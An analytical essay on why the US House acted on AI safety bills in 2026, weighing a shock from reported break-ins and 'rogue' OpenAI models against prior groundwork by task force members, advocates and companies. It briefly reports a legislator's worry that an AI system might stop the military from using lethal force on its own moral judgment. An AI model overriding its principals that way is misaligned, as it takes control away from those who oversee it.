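The membership of the caucus is evidence for the groundwork explanation, though advocates did not necessarily do that groundwork. Eight of its 29 members had served on the House's AI task force in 2024. A third of the task force's 24 members joined the caucus, compared with about 5 percent of the rest of the House. These eight had spent months on AI before the break-ins. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) reports that the whole task force endorsed 14 bills, some of which advanced in committee and then stalled. But members who already cared about AI were more likely to join both groups,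 so the task force may not have changed anyone's mind.

The timing of the first bill also suggests that some of the work came earlier. Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) is dated July 23, the day ABC News ran its report on OpenAI's rogue models. The bill would let the homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials, order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Settling who may order a shutdown and finding a sponsor from the other party usually take longer than the few days in which an office can write a short bill.

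Safety groups were working with some of the same members on another bill, which would let AI companies share information about security threats without breaking competition law. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* lists 13 endorsers, including Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Network and Google. The announcement is undated, but it probably came before the break-ins, since his later announcements mention them and this one doesn't. Five of the bill's eight House backers later joined the caucus. On this bill, at least, safety groups had a public role before the break-ins, though it was easy to get because the bill gave companies something they wanted.

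Some members were already worried before July. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes an earlier House hearing at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that no AI should be released "until we know it's safe". At the House roundtable in April 2026, fear of destruction was one of many concerns. According to Representative Dave Min's office, one member asked about staff who put government data into chatbots, and another worried that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.

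Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, gave the clearest statement in favor of groundwork. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard for years about the threat to humankind. He didn't name the people who taught him, and a senator has reason to look well prepared after a crisis. Even if his account is accurate, companies did some of the groundwork.

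Companies were trying to shape the bills. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9 to urge them to pass safety legislation. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The three main bills in December were all tougher than Anthropic's draft, so their sponsors hadn't simply copied the best-connected company in the debate.

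The public record probably understates how much offices relied on small groups. Press releases in 2024 quoted the Center for AI Policy three times but didn't mention the three edits, which mattered more. Sponsors have good reason to credit a well-publicized break-in instead of an advocate whose funding a journalist might investigate. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Don Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders", without saying which ones.

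On balance, the shock explains the timing better. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws, but by December no successor to it would have done so, and briefings that had gone on since 2023 can't easily account for such a sudden change. Groundwork better explains why certain members moved first. The evidence that the small groups did that groundwork is much weaker, because those members also learned from the task force, the companies and the 2023 hearings. The Center for AI Policy's closure is also evidence for the shock. Congress did more on AI risk in the five months after the break-ins than during the center's whole existence, and offices that had relied on the center found someone else to ask.

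A researcher could get closer to an answer by asking the 29 caucus offices which outsiders they called in the month after the break-ins, and when they first met each one. If the offices knew most of them before July, the years of meetings mattered. The researcher would need to ask soon, because aides who leave will take their calendars and memories with them.
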